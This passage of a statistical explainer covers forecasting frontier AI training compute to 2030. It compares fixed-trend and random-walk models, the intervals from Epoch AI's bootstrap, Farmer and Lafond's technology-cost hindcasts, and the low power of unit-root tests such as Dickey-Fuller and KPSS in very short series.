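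With a series this short, it is more informative to calculate the interval for several assumed values of r and report how much it changes. In the worked example, the factor of 19 assumes that the deviations are independent, and it grows to nearly 100 if half of each deviation persists. If all of each deviation persists, compute follows a random walk and the interval needs a different formula.

### What Epoch AI's intervals cover

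Epoch AI avoids the shortage of annual observations by fitting its lines to individual models, and usually calculates its intervals with a bootstrap. Its study of what drives compute growth used 63 models released since 2018 that were in the top ten when they came out. Epoch AI drew 500 random samples of 63 from these models, with replacement, and fitted a log-linear trend to each sample. The median growth factor was 4.17x a year, and 80% of the results were between 3.74x and 4.62x. The matching 90% interval would be about 3.6x to 4.8x.

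The bootstrap shows how much the growth rate depends on which models happen to be in the sample. It also reflects random errors in the compute estimates, since these are part of the scatter among models. It doesn't require the scatter to be equal in every year. Epoch AI also excluded models fine-tuned from a base model. Its result changed little when it used the top 5 or top 15 models, or started a year earlier or later.

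However, resampling models one by one treats them as independent, so it doesn't account for shocks and estimation errors that affect many models at once. Epoch AI notes that the speed of leading AI chips rises in steps from one generation to the next. Models trained on the same generation will therefore also tend to be above or below a smooth trend together. Every bootstrap sample contains models from each period in roughly the original proportions, so these shared deviations hardly vary between samples and barely affect the interval.

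If there are m models a year and a share ρ of the variance around the trend is common to all models from the same year, the variance of the slope is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the models were independent. With ten models a year and ρ = 0.2, this factor is 2.8, so the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide on the log scale. An interval of 4x to 6x would become 3.5x to 6.9x. If the common deviations persist from year to year, the interval should be wider still.

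Analysts can resample whole years instead of individual models, which keeps together the deviations that models from the same year share. But the original problem remains, because the data cover too few years.

A bootstrap interval for the slope also leaves out the scatter of future models. Epoch AI measured this scatter in its 2024 report by repeatedly fitting a line to nine tenths of the frontier models and predicting the rest. For a simple exponential from 2010 to May 2024, excluding two AlphaGo systems, the mean squared error was 0.53. A typical miss was about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. Even if the line were known exactly, a 90% range for one new frontier model would extend a factor of about 16 above and below it. The same fit gave a confidence interval of 4.9x to 5.7x for the growth rate.

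The interval of 4x to 6x a year around the current 5x is an interval for a slope in this sense. Over five years of growth from Grok 4, it gives a range that extends a factor of 2.8 either side of the middle, compared with a factor of 19 in the worked example. This range is not a forecast interval for the largest training run in 2030, for several reasons.

One problem is that the range starts at zero width at the latest record, as if the trend line passed exactly through Grok 4. A fitted line pivots around the mean date of its data, so the effect of a slope error grows with distance from that date. If the mean date is mid-2023, as in the worked example, the end of 2030 is seven and a half years away, and the same slope interval of 4x to 6x per year gives a range of a factor of 4.6 either side of the central estimate. Adding the worked example's scatter and uncertainty about the level widens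 this to a factor of roughly 9. That is still narrower than the earlier factor of 19 because Epoch AI's slope interval is based on many more models, but the narrower range is only as trustworthy as the assumption that those models are independent.

The 5x trend also describes the five largest models as a group, and the largest can use far more compute than is typical for that group. In September 2025, the largest model in Epoch AI's table had used ten times as much compute as the fifth largest. A forecast of the largest run has to add the gap between that run and the group's trend, and this gap varies a lot from year to year.

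Epoch AI extrapolates bootstrapped trends to estimate when training runs will reach the longest duration that is economically worthwhile. It repeatedly samples a trend in training time and an estimate of that limit, and records when they meet. The median date is May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses the same approach to compare frontier compute since 2020, which grows 4.8x a year (4.1x to 5.6x), with the compute of a run fixed at one year, which grows 3.2x a year (2.3x to 4.3x). The 90% interval for the date describes when the two trends cross, and an individual developer could reach the limit well before or after that.

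If growth slows at the crossing date, the slope changes more than three years before the end of 2030. A prediction interval for 2030 from a single fixed line does not allow for that change.

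## Fitting a trend that drifts

If every deviation from the trend persists in full, compute has no fixed line to return to. The simplest model of this kind is the random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + b + e_t

Here y is the log₁₀ of training compute, b is the drift, or average annual change, and e_t is a new shock. The shocks are independent of one another, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K. Applying the equation year after year from a starting value y_0 gives

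y_t = y_0 + b·t + (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_t)

The first two terms give the same straight line as before. An observation differs from that line by only the current deviation in the fixed-trend model, but by the sum of all the shocks so far in the random walk.

### Two points determine the drift

The natural estimate of b is the average of the annual changes. When an analyst adds up the changes, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they all cancel. With m annual changes, this leaves

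b̂ = (y_m − y_0)/m

so the estimate depends only on the first and last observations. In the worked example it is (26.70 − 23.49)/5 = 0.642 orders of magnitude a year, or growth of 4.4x a year. Replacing FLAN 137B with ERNIE 3.0 Titan for 2021, which made the fixed line steeper, has no effect on the drift. The four middle observations matter only for the size of the shocks.

The slope of the fixed line is also an average of the annual changes. It weights the five changes at 14%, 23%, 26%, 23% and 14%, while the drift weights each at 20%. The two growth rates are therefore close, even though the models make different assumptions about how compute behaves.

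The drift depends on two points, so it is sensitive to errors in either. If Grok 4 used half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the growth rate would fall to 3.8x a year. The random-walk forecast for 2030 would fall by a factor of four, because the error lowers both the forecast's starting level and its growth rate. The forecast from the fixed line would fall by a factor of 2.4.

Revisions of this kind do happen. *Compute-intensive models*, an online table, gives 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, while Epoch AI lists it at 3.5 × 10²⁶. Revisions to the first observation can cause just as much trouble. An Epoch AI report on large-scale models put AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero above 10²³ FLOP. A series of records starting from them in 2017 has a drift of at most 2.9x a year up to the end of 2025. Later estimates make GNMT the 2017 record instead, which raises the drift to 4.1x a year.

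### How the forecast error grows

To forecast h years ahead, the analyst starts from the latest observation and adds h years of estimated drift. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derive the error of this forecast in a few steps. The actual value will be the latest observation plus h years of true drift plus h new shocks. Subtracting the forecast gives

error = h·(b − b̂) + (e_1 + … + e_h)

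where the shocks are now the future ones. They are independent, so their variances add up to h·K². The estimated drift is an average of m independent changes, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying the drift by h multiplies this variance by h². Past shocks determine the error in the drift and are independent of future shocks, so the two parts also add:

forecast variance = K²·(h + h²/m)

The first part remains even with a very long series. The second shrinks with more data but grows faster than the first as the forecast horizon lengthens, and it becomes the larger of the two when the horizon is longer than the series.

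The analyst also has to estimate K from the same few changes, by summing their squared distances from b̂, dividing by m − 1 and taking the square root. This replaces the normal distribution with a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. When Farmer and Lafond divide each squared error by the estimated variance, its expected value is

((m − 1)/(m − 3))·(h + h²/m)

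With five changes the first factor is 2, and with three it is infinite.

If forecasters know the parameters, uncertainty grows without limit for a random walk and stays bounded for a fixed line. Forecasters often describe this difference without stating the condition. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that when the parameters have to be estimated, forecast variance eventually grows with the square of the horizon in both models. The size of that variance still differs greatly between them.

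### The two forecasts compared

The five annual changes in the worked example are 0.81, 0.13, 1.27, 0.00 and 1.00. Their squared distances from their mean, 0.642, sum to 1.225. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives K = 0.55, so a typical shock multiplies or divides compute by about 3.6. The standard error of the drift is 0.55/√5, or 0.25, and the 90% interval for the growth rate runs from 1.3x to 15x a year, compared with 2.9x to 5.8x for the fixed line.

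At the end of 2030, h and m are both 5, so the forecast variance is 10K², half from future shocks and half from the error in the drift. Its square root is 1.75, and multiplying by 2.13 gives an interval of ±3.7 orders of magnitude. The next table compares the models at three dates. Each factor shows how far the 90% prediction interval extends above and below the central forecast.

| Year-end | Fixed line (FLOP) | Factor | Random walk (FLOP) | Factor |
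|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 7 | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 20 |
| 2028 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 11 | 4.2 × 10²⁸ | 380 |
| 2030 | 4.6 × 10²⁹ | 19 | 8.1 × 10²⁹ | 5,400 |

The central forecasts for 2030 differ by less than a factor of two, but the random walk's interval is almost three times as wide on the log scale. It runs from 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 4.4 × 10³³ FLOP, and neither end is credible. The lower end is below the existing record, as it was in the fixed line's interval for 2026. The model puts the probability of a lower record at about 17% in 2026 and about 7% in 2030. If an H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, reaching the upper end would take roughly 300,000 data centres the size of Colossus 2, each running for a year at 30% of full speed.

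Some of this width comes from having so little data, but a forecaster who knew the drift and K exactly would still report ±2.0 orders of magnitude for 2030, a factor of about 100 either way.

One way to stop the record from falling is to draw future changes at random from the five observed ones, none of which is negative. The resulting 90% range for 2030 is about ±1.8 orders of magnitude. This range is too narrow because the method treats the five observed changes as the only ones possible in a year and leaves out uncertainty about the drift.

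### Adding a flat year

The random walk forecast is sensitive to the latest observation, which may be missing. Suppose an analyst finds no public estimate above Grok 4's by the end of 2026 and uses Grok 4's estimate again for that year. The series then has six annual changes, and the drift falls to 3.21/6 = 0.535 orders of magnitude, or 3.4x, a year. The forecast for 2030 falls from 8.1 × 10²⁹ to 6.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly twelve times lower. About 0.64 orders of magnitude of the drop come from losing a year of growth, and the other 0.43 from slower growth over the remaining four years.

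The same flat year lowers the fixed-line forecast by a factor of only 2.8, to 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, because that model treats most of the shortfall as temporary. If the record did not grow that year, the random walk's larger cut may be right. If the year looks flat only because of missing disclosures, the random-walk forecast is about twelve times too low. Leaving 2026 blank keeps that forecast at 8.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

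### The cost of choosing the wrong model

Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, studied what happens when a forecaster fits a trend-stationary model to difference-stationary data, or the reverse. The growth rate's reported standard error is wrong by a factor of roughly the square root of the sample size, and whether it is too large or too small depends on which model was wrongly fitted.

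In simulated series of 100 observations that followed a fixed trend, the random-walk model's standard error for the growth rate was about ten times too large. In series that followed a random walk, the fixed-trend model's standard error was about twelve times too small. The random-walk model overstates the uncertainty in the first case because deviations from a fixed trend cancel out between one change and the next, while its formula is derived for deviations that accumulate.

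The same kind of error occurs in short series, but it is smaller. If the worked example is a random walk with K = 0.55, the slope of the fitted line has a true standard error of 0.25, nearly four times the 0.069 that the regression gives. If it instead follows a fixed trend with independent deviations, the estimated drift has a true standard error of about 0.08, a third of what the random-walk formula gives.

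Choosing the wrong model affects the central forecast much less than it affects the range. With six observations and a five-year horizon, using the fixed line when the data follow a random walk raises the mean squared error by only 9%. Using the random walk when the data follow a fixed trend with independent deviations raises it by 37%. Either model can therefore provide a single number for 2030 with little loss of accuracy, but estimating a range requires deciding how much of each deviation lasts.

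Clements and Hendry also compared the two models on British national income from 1870 to 1993. The random walk was more accurate for forecasts 25 and 50 years ahead, and the fixed trend was more accurate at 75 and 100. The fixed trend's intervals were generally too narrow and the random walk's too wide. The comparison used one series and one forecast per horizon, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show which model is usually better.

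### Farmer and Lafond's test on 53 technologies

Six observations are too few to test the random walk's error formula. Farmer and Lafond tested it by pooling many short series. They took the costs of 66 technologies, mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant. The remaining 53 included transistors, solar modules, DNA sequencing, Danish wind turbines, Japanese beer and many industrial chemicals. Many of the series had only 15 or 20 annual observations.

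For each technology they made hindcasts, which are forecasts from only the data available at a past date. They estimated the drift and K from the latest five annual changes, forecast the cost in every later year on record, then moved forward a year and repeated this. They chose this very short window because it allowed many forecasts, 6,391 in all, at horizons of up to 20 years. The worked example also has five changes, so the test shows quite directly how such a forecast performs on other technologies.

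Dividing each error by the estimated K puts slow and fast technologies on the same scale. The squared errors then grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but they were about twice the predicted size at every horizon. Forecasts from neighbouring years share data, so Farmer and Lafond could not use standard significance tests. They instead simulated copies of the whole dataset and found that the excess was far too large to be chance.

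They explained it by allowing neighbouring shocks to be correlated:

y_t − y_(t−1) = b + v_t + θ·v_(t−1)

where v_t is a new shock and θ is the fraction of it that enters the series a second time a year later. With θ = 0.63, a shock of one unit eventually moves the series by 1.63 units. The annual changes then understate how far the series can wander. If the shocks v_t have a standard deviation of σ, K² equals (1 + θ²)σ², and the forecast variance is

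σ²·[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)·(h + h²/m)]

With θ = 0, this is the earlier formula. Farmer and Lafond could not reliably estimate θ for individual technologies from such short series, so they looked for one value to match the forecast errors of all 53. At θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at nearly every horizon, and the distribution of errors also fitted. The average of the individual estimates was 0.25, which their tests rejected. Because they chose 0.63 to match these same errors, the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of new data would be. It is still some evidence, since a single value could easily have failed to fit 20 horizons.

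For compute in 2030, the formula with θ = 0.63 widens the interval from ±3.7 to about ±4.8 orders of magnitude. The formula is only approximate for such short windows, and doubling the squared error, as in the hindcasts, gives ±5.3. This correction may not suit training compute. Many of the cost figures are yearly averages, and averaging makes successive changes positively correlated even when the underlying shocks are independent. Year-end compute records are not averages, and their large and small changes have alternated so far. However, a data-centre programme that raises compute two years in a row would still produce the positive correlation that the model describes.

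### The case against the fixed trend

An earlier study with nearly the same data used fixed trends. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) fitted six formulas for falling costs to 62 technologies, including a straight line in log cost against time. They noted that starting each forecast from the last observation would turn this line into a random walk, but decided against it, partly to follow earlier work and partly because their own method gave more stable errors.

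Solar costs had risen above trend in the last years of Nagy and colleagues' data, so their forecast dropped sharply back to the line in its first year. They reported that industry experts also expected the rise to be short-lived.

Farmer and Lafond argue that the random walk is the better model, mainly because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short horizons. Its error formula also follows from the model, whereas the fixed-trend study needed ad hoc assumptions to combine errors from different horizons. Farmer and Lafond did not rely on unit-root tests, which are ineffective in series this short. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), which relates costs to cumulative production, also models annual changes. In about half of its technologies, a regression on levels left residuals so strongly correlated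 that the apparent relationship might have been spurious.

Better accuracy at short horizons shows that many deviations last for several years, but not that they are permanent. A fixed trend with slowly fading deviations would produce the same result. Assuming a random walk isn't always best, either. Diebold and Kilian (2000), in *Unit Root Tests Are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, found that testing for a unit root first routinely gave better forecasts than always modelling changes rather than levels.

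### From unit costs to training compute

Farmer and Lafond's results are about unit costs, but training compute also depends on how much companies decide to spend. Epoch AI estimates that spending on training the largest models grows 2.4x a year, or 0.38 orders of magnitude. If compute grows 5x a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude, spending accounts for a little over half of that growth. This split is rough because the two estimates don't cover exactly the same models and years.

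Shocks to cost may last longer than shocks to spending. A cheaper way to make a chip usually stays known, while a company can raise or cut its training budget for a single year. Spending also cannot grow faster than the available money forever, a limit that does not apply to falling unit costs.

In this respect, compute is more like the quantity of a technology produced than its unit cost. Farmer and Lafond looked briefly at production and thought it more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential trend. The growth of wind power changed abruptly around 1988, and an extrapolation of nuclear power made in 1980 would have been far too optimistic by the time they wrote. They extrapolated the growth of solar energy without giving an error estimate.

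In the cost data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, and this pattern carries over surprisingly well to compute. Farmer and Lafond fitted a line to it, and for a drift as fast as compute's, the line gives a K of about 0.50 orders of magnitude, close to the 0.55 in the worked example. This is a long extrapolation, because compute grows almost twice as fast in log terms as the cost of DNA sequencing fell, and sequencing was the fastest-improving technology in the data.

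The cost studies do not establish whether trend forecasts tend to overestimate or underestimate progress. Farmer and Lafond's method somewhat overestimated progress at long horizons, although the bias was not significant up to 11 years. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison of six energy technologies in which all the methods, including expert judgement, tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

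### Separating the trend from measurement error

The random walk treats every change in the data as a real change in compute, even when part of it comes from errors in the estimates. A state-space model separates the two by using one equation for the unobserved trend level and another for the measurements:

L(t + d) = L(t) + b·d + shock, with variance K²·d

y(t) = L(t) + measurement error, with variance R

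Here L is the level, d is the time between two observations in years, and R reflects how precise the estimate is. Each model can have its own value of R. The dates don't have to be evenly spaced, because a longer gap brings more growth and more uncertainty.

The usual way to estimate the level is the Kalman filter, which repeats two steps. It first predicts the level at the next date and calculates the variance P of that prediction. When a measurement arrives, it moves the prediction a fraction P/(P + R) of the way towards the new value, where R is the variance of the measurement error. Precise measurements therefore move the estimate more than noisy ones.

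Suppose a forecaster treats the 2024 record of 25.70 as exact and predicts 26.34 for the end of 2025, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Grok 4 is then estimated at 26.70. If that estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3 with 90% confidence, the filter moves 75% of the way from the prediction to the estimate and puts the level at 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the estimate is accurate only to within a factor of 31, the filter moves 23% of the way, to 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. When there is no measurement, as in 2026, the filter keeps its prediction and the variance grows.

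Analysts can also run the calculation backwards, using later data to revise earlier levels, which is called smoothing. *Time-variable parameter and trend estimation in non-stationary economic time series* (Young, 1994) combined filtering and smoothing to separate long-term trends from small disturbances, using American output and unemployment as an example.

In the worked example, independent errors at the factor-of-3 grade would account for about half of the variance in the annual changes. The true K would then be just under 0.4, and the interval for 2030 would narrow from ±3.7 to about ±2.9 orders of magnitude. Errors at the next grade, a factor of 10, would on average produce more variation than the series shows. Five annual changes are too few to separate K from R reliably, so it is better to take R from Epoch AI's accuracy grades than to estimate it from the series.

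The filter also assumes that measurement errors average zero and are independent. Compute estimates for record-setting models tend to be too high, so their errors don't average zero. Errors also aren't independent when one estimate is based on another. Epoch AI inferred the compute of Claude Opus 4 partly from its figure for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an error in the Sonnet figure would carry over to the Opus 4 estimate.

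### A growth rate that changes

So far the drift itself has been constant. The local linear trend, a model associated with the econometrician Andrew Harvey, lets the growth rate follow its own random walk:

L_t = L_(t−1) + b_(t−1) + e_t

b_t = b_(t−1) + z_t

where z_t is a shock to the growth rate with standard deviation q. A shock to the level moves every later forecast by the same amount, but a shock to the growth rate adds to the level again each year. One that arrives in the first year of a five-year forecast affects the level four times, one in the second year three times, and so on. Over h years, these shocks contribute

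q²·(1² + 2² + … + (h − 1)²) = q²·h(h − 1)(2h − 1)/6

to the forecast variance. For long horizons this is close to q²·h³/3, so it grows with the cube of the horizon.

If q = 0.1 orders of magnitude, a typical annual shock turns growth of 5x into 6.3x or 4.0x. With K = 0.55, accumulated level shocks produce a variance of 1.53 over five years, and changes in the growth rate add 0.30. Over ten years, level shocks produce 3.06 and changes in the growth rate add 2.85, nearly doubling the variance. Uncertainty about the current growth rate adds further variance. This uncertainty is larger than under a constant drift because older observations are less informative about how fast compute is growing now.

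Six observations are too few to estimate q, and in short series the best-fitting value is often exactly zero even when the growth rate does change. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts offer some indirect evidence. The forecast errors shrank as the window lengthened from 4 to 16 annual changes, and grew with the horizon about as fast as a constant drift implies. If growth rates had wandered a lot, old data would have helped less and the errors would have grown faster. A constant drift is therefore a reasonable approximation for unit costs over a decade or two. Training compute depends heavily on spending, so a forecaster should calculate the range with several values of q and report how much it widens as q increases.

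## Testing which kind of trend the data follow

In the worked example, the 90% interval for 2030 extends a factor of 19 on either side of the forecast if compute follows a fixed line, and a factor of 5,400 if it follows a random walk. Economists have several tests for deciding between such models. In most of them, the default hypothesis is that the series has a unit root, meaning that shocks to it never fade.

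### The Dickey-Fuller test

The statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller published the standard test in 1979. It starts from the fixed line with AR(1) deviations:

y_t = a + b·t + u_t, where u_t = r·u_(t−1) + e_t

If r, the share of a deviation that survives a year, is between −1 and 1, the trend is deterministic. If r is exactly 1, the series has a unit root. Substituting the second equation into the first and subtracting y_(t−1) gives the regression that the analyst estimates:

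y_t − y_(t−1) = c + d·t + π·y_(t−1) + e_t

where π = r − 1 and d = −π·b. The test statistic is the least-squares estimate of π divided by its standard error. Under the default hypothesis π is zero, which makes d zero as well and leaves a random walk with drift. If π is negative, compute tends to grow more slowly after a year above the line and faster after a year below it.

Campbell and Perron (1991) explain in *Pitfalls and Opportunities* that the regression needs the term d·t to describe a series that returns to a rising line. Without that term, the only alternative to a random walk would be a series that returns to a constant level, which training compute does not do.

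The statistic is calculated like an ordinary t statistic but doesn't follow the t distribution. Under the default hypothesis, y_(t−1) is itself a random walk, built from the same shocks as the changes. A line fitted through a random walk also passes through the middle of it, so the series appears to keep returning to the line. This makes the estimate of π negative on average even when the true value is zero. In a large sample with a trend term, an analyst using the usual one-sided critical value of −1.64 would reject a true random walk more than half the time. The correct 5% critical value is −3.41 in very large samples, −3.50 with 50 observations and about −3.6 with 25.

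The worked example has five annual changes and the regression estimates three coefficients, leaving two degrees of freedom. The estimate of π is −1.95 and its standard error is 0.30, so the statistic is −6.5. With so little data, the critical value is much further from zero than −3.6. If the shocks are normally distributed, it is about −6, so the test narrowly rejects the random walk.

This result is too fragile to rely on. The estimate implies that r is −0.95, so a year above the line would be followed by a year almost as far below it. It is hard to see why training runs would behave like that. The statistic would have been −3.3 if Google had announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra a month later, and it would be −3.7 if ERNIE 3.0 Titan were used for 2021. Neither value would reject the random walk.

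When the shocks are autocorrelated, analysts usually add past changes to the regression, which makes it the augmented Dickey-Fuller test. In the worked example, adding one past change would leave four observations to estimate four coefficients. The equation would fit perfectly, so analysts could not calculate a standard error.

### KPSS and a more powerful test

In 1992 Denis Kwiatkowski, Peter Phillips, Peter Schmidt and Yongcheol Shin proposed the KPSS test, which has the opposite default. It models the series as the sum of a fixed line, a random walk and a stationary error. The default hypothesis is that the random walk has zero variance, which leaves only the line and the error.

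To carry out the test, the analyst fits the line and adds up the residuals year by year. If S_t is the running total up to year t, the statistic is

KPSS = Σ S_t² / (n²·λ²)

where n is the number of observations and λ² estimates the variance of the residuals, with an allowance for autocorrelation. Around a fixed line, positive and negative residuals soon cancel and the totals stay small. A random walk stays on one side of the line for longer, which makes the totals large. The 5% critical value for a series with a trend is 0.146 in large samples.

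Without the allowance for autocorrelation, the statistic for the worked example is 0.045, so the test does not reject the fixed line. Rejection was very unlikely with only six observations, because the statistic then cannot exceed 1/6 (0.167) and reaches that maximum only if the residuals form a smooth wave. Even then, the usual allowance for one year of autocorrelation reduces it to 0.13, which is below the critical value.

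Analysts often run both kinds of test. If Dickey-Fuller rejects and KPSS does not, the data favour a fixed trend, and the reverse result favours a stochastic one. If both reject, neither simple model fits, perhaps because the trend has changed. If neither rejects, the data are compatible with both models, and a test's failure to reject its default model does not confirm that model. When deviations fade slowly, KPSS can also reject a fixed trend that is real. Diebold and Kilian cite simulations in which tests of this type did so far too often in finite samples, and ordinary corrections did not fix this.

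Elliott, Rothenberg and Stock (1996), in *Efficient Tests for an Autoregressive Unit Root*, looked for the maximum power a unit-root test could have. They found that the Dickey-Fuller test loses power because ordinary least squares estimates the trend inefficiently when r is close to one. Their version subtracts (1 − 13.5/n) times the previous value from each observation, transforms the constant and the time trend in the same way, and estimates the trend line from the transformed data. It then subtracts this line from the original series and runs the Dickey-Fuller regression on the result, without a constant or trend.

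In simulations with 100 observations, where 80% of each deviation survived to the next period, the new test rejected the unit root 61% of the time and the original test 39%. When 90% survived, the rates were 24% and 15%. The method does not suit six observations, because the fraction of the previous value to subtract would be −1.25, which means adding 1.25 times that value.

Noisy compute estimates can make these tests reject a random walk too often. If an estimate is too high one year and the next is accurate, the first change is too large and the second too small, which resembles a return to the trend. The same simulations by Elliott and colleagues included random walks whose changes had this kind of negative correlation. Both tests were meant to wrongly reject the unit root 5% of the time. When the correlation was equivalent to measurement error supplying 80% of the variance in the changes,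 the Dickey-Fuller test did so 9% of the time and the new test 11%. When it was equivalent to measurement error supplying almost all of the variance, both did so 58% of the time. Measurement error could account for half or more of the variance in the worked example's annual changes, so the narrow rejection of the random walk there could be due to errors in the estimates.

### How much data the tests need

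In the large-sample theory of Elliott and colleagues, power depends only on n(r − 1), where n is the length of the series and r reflects how quickly deviations fade. For a 5% test that allows for a trend, the highest achievable power is 50% when n(r − 1) is −13.5. The ordinary Dickey-Fuller test needs about 1.25 times as many observations to reach the same power. The table shows how many years of annual data each test needs for a 50% chance of detecting a fixed trend.

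| Share of a deviation surviving each year | Best possible test | Dickey-Fuller test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 years | 19 years |
| 0.5 | 27 years | 34 years |
| 0.7 | 45 years | 56 years |
| 0.8 | 68 years | 84 years |
| 0.9 | 135 years | 169 years |

With the fifteen or so annual observations since 2010, the best possible test has an even chance of detecting a return to trend only if 90% of each deviation disappears within a year. With six observations, the same chance would require r, the share of a deviation that remains after a year, to be −1.25. This is impossible for a stationary process because deviations would switch sign and grow every year.

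This theory assumes a long series and an r close to one, so it is only a rough guide for training compute, though it is fairly accurate at 25 observations. Podivinsky and King (2000), in *The Exact Power Envelope of Tests for a Unit Root*, calculated the maximum power for samples of 25 and 50 without the large-sample approximation. With 25 observations and half of each deviation surviving to the next observation, n(r − 1) is −12.5 and the maximum power was 46%, close to the theory's prediction. An existing test reached 43%, so a better test could add only about three percentage points. They describe the best possible power against fixed trends with slowly fading deviations as "awful".

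Their exact figures also give a rough idea of the power for shorter series. A series of 15 observations in which half of each deviation survives has the same n(r − 1) as a series of 50 in which 85% survives, for which the maximum power is 19%. For six observations with independent deviations, n(r − 1) is close to that of a case with a maximum power of 15%. If half of each deviation survives, the corresponding maximum for six observations is 7% or 8%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

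Including more models per year does little to help determine which kind of trend the data follow. In *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*, Perron and Shiller calculated the power of several tests for samples that covered a fixed period but had different numbers of observations. In a wide range of cases, the power of two of the tests depended more on the length of the period than on the number of observations. The power of a third eventually fell quickly as they added observations.

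The number n(r − 1) helps to explain this. If half of each deviation survives a year and the series covers fifteen years, n(r − 1) is −7.5 with annual data. Monthly data for the same period give 180 observations, but 94% of a deviation survives from one month to the next, so the number only falls to −10.1. Even daily data would leave it at −10.4, well short of the −13.5 needed for an even chance. Another fifteen years of annual data would take it to −15. Using more models does reduce the damage from measurement error, though.

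### Models that are almost the same

Low power usually comes from having too few observations. Cochrane (1991), in *A critique of the application of unit root tests*, argues that a more basic difficulty exists, because every deterministic trend has near-copies among stochastic trends, and vice versa. In any finite sample, some of these near-copies are too close to the original for a test to tell them apart. He cites Stephen Blough's 1988 working paper on the same subject, *On the impossibility of testing for unit roots and cointegration in finite samples*.

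Adding a very small random walk to a fixed trend produces a series that is nearly the same. In the worked example, the records scatter around the line by 0.29 orders of magnitude. Suppose that compute also has a permanent shock each year with a standard deviation of 0.03. The series now has a unit root, since part of each year's movement never fades. But after five years the permanent shocks add up to a standard deviation of only 0.07, and they would take more than 90 years to match the scatter. A forecaster who ignored them would still get nearly the right interval for 2030.

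A fixed trend can closely resemble a random walk if deviations from it fade extremely slowly. If 98% of a deviation remains after each year, about 90% remains after five. The trend is technically deterministic, but for a forecast of 2030 it behaves much like a random walk.

For forecasting, estimating how much of a shock will remain at the forecast horizon is therefore more useful than establishing whether r is exactly one. After five years, 3% of the shock remains if r is 0.5, 33% if r is 0.8 and 59% if r is 0.9. This share is also difficult to estimate from a short series.

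Cochrane points out that every unit-root test avoids the problem by restricting the set of processes allowed. Dickey and Fuller, for instance, assumed that a fixed number of past values was enough to describe the series. An analyst could also compare a pure random walk with a fixed trend and assume that nothing in between is possible. That would be a strong assumption for training compute, because some shocks probably last and others do not.

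He also argues that such cases are more than a technical curiosity. Earlier studies had found that American output, exchange rates and stock prices might be borderline, with changes that seemed to persist for a while and then partly reversed over many years. He estimates that measuring their permanent component takes at least five or ten years. If deviations in training compute reversed that slowly, the record since 2010 would contain only two or three such episodes.

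Campbell and Perron agree that telling the two kinds of process apart in finite samples raises serious conceptual difficulties, but they think unit-root methods have many practical uses. In a published comment on their survey, Cochrane objected in particular to running these tests before the main analysis and then relying on the result.

### Testing as a way to choose a forecast

Economists had often used the tests to learn about the economy itself. In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 macroeconomic series for unit roots, in a paper that Campbell and Perron call seminal. Nelson and Plosser thought the results were evidence on whether recessions have lasting effects on output. Later researchers found that standard tests had little power to settle the question with such data.

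A test that often picks the wrong model can still be useful for forecasting if its mistakes add little to the forecast error. Diebold and Kilian studied this using simulated series that had a trend and a known r of 0.5, 0.9, 0.97, 0.99 or 1. Each series had 25 to 1,000 observations, and the forecasts were for 1 to 100 periods ahead. They set most of the other values to match American output and ran 20,000 trials for each combination. They compared always fitting a trend with an estimated r, always using a random walk with drift, and choosing between the two with a 5% Dickey-Fuller test.

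Choosing by test was almost never worse than always using the random walk, but its advantage depended on r. When r was close to one, the test rarely rejected the random walk, so both approaches usually gave the same forecast. The test usually rejected it when r was 0.5, and the trend model then forecast much better. In long samples, the random walk's squared error at distant horizons was about twice the trend model's, because the random walk forecast carries the current deviation from trend forward and its error therefore includes both that deviation and the future one.

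But testing did not always beat the trend model. For annual data, with samples of 40 to 160 observations, testing improved forecasts whenever r was at least 0.97. When r was 0.9, it helped in samples of up to 70 observations, and when r was 0.5, testing and the trend model did equally well. In small samples with slowly fading shocks, even a wrongly chosen random walk could forecast better than the correct model. Least squares tends to underestimate r, and sometimes gives an estimate above one, which produces absurd long-range forecasts.

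These results apply only partly to training compute. Even the smallest simulated samples had 25 observations, and the random walk did better largely because r is hard to estimate. The fixed line in the worked example assumes that deviations are independent, so it does not require estimating r, and a bad estimate cannot make its central forecast explode.

With so few observations, testing first also means using the random walk most of the time. If the best test has 15% power, it fails to reject the random walk 85% of the time, even when deviations from the trend fade within a year. Diebold and Kilian suggest that a significance level other than 5% might produce better forecasts. A forecaster could reasonably choose a higher level for training compute, but would then reject the random walk more often when it is the correct model.

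### What a forecaster can do without an answer

The simplest option is to report the two intervals separately and state the assumption behind each. This works less well when someone needs a single range, for example to plan how much electricity a training run might require.

In that case the forecaster can give each model a probability and combine their forecast distributions. The next table shows this for the worked example.

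| Probability of a random walk | 90% interval for the end of 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 × 10²⁸ to 8.9 × 10³⁰ |
| 20% | 8 × 10²⁷ to 4 × 10³¹ |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10²⁷ to 4.5 × 10³² |
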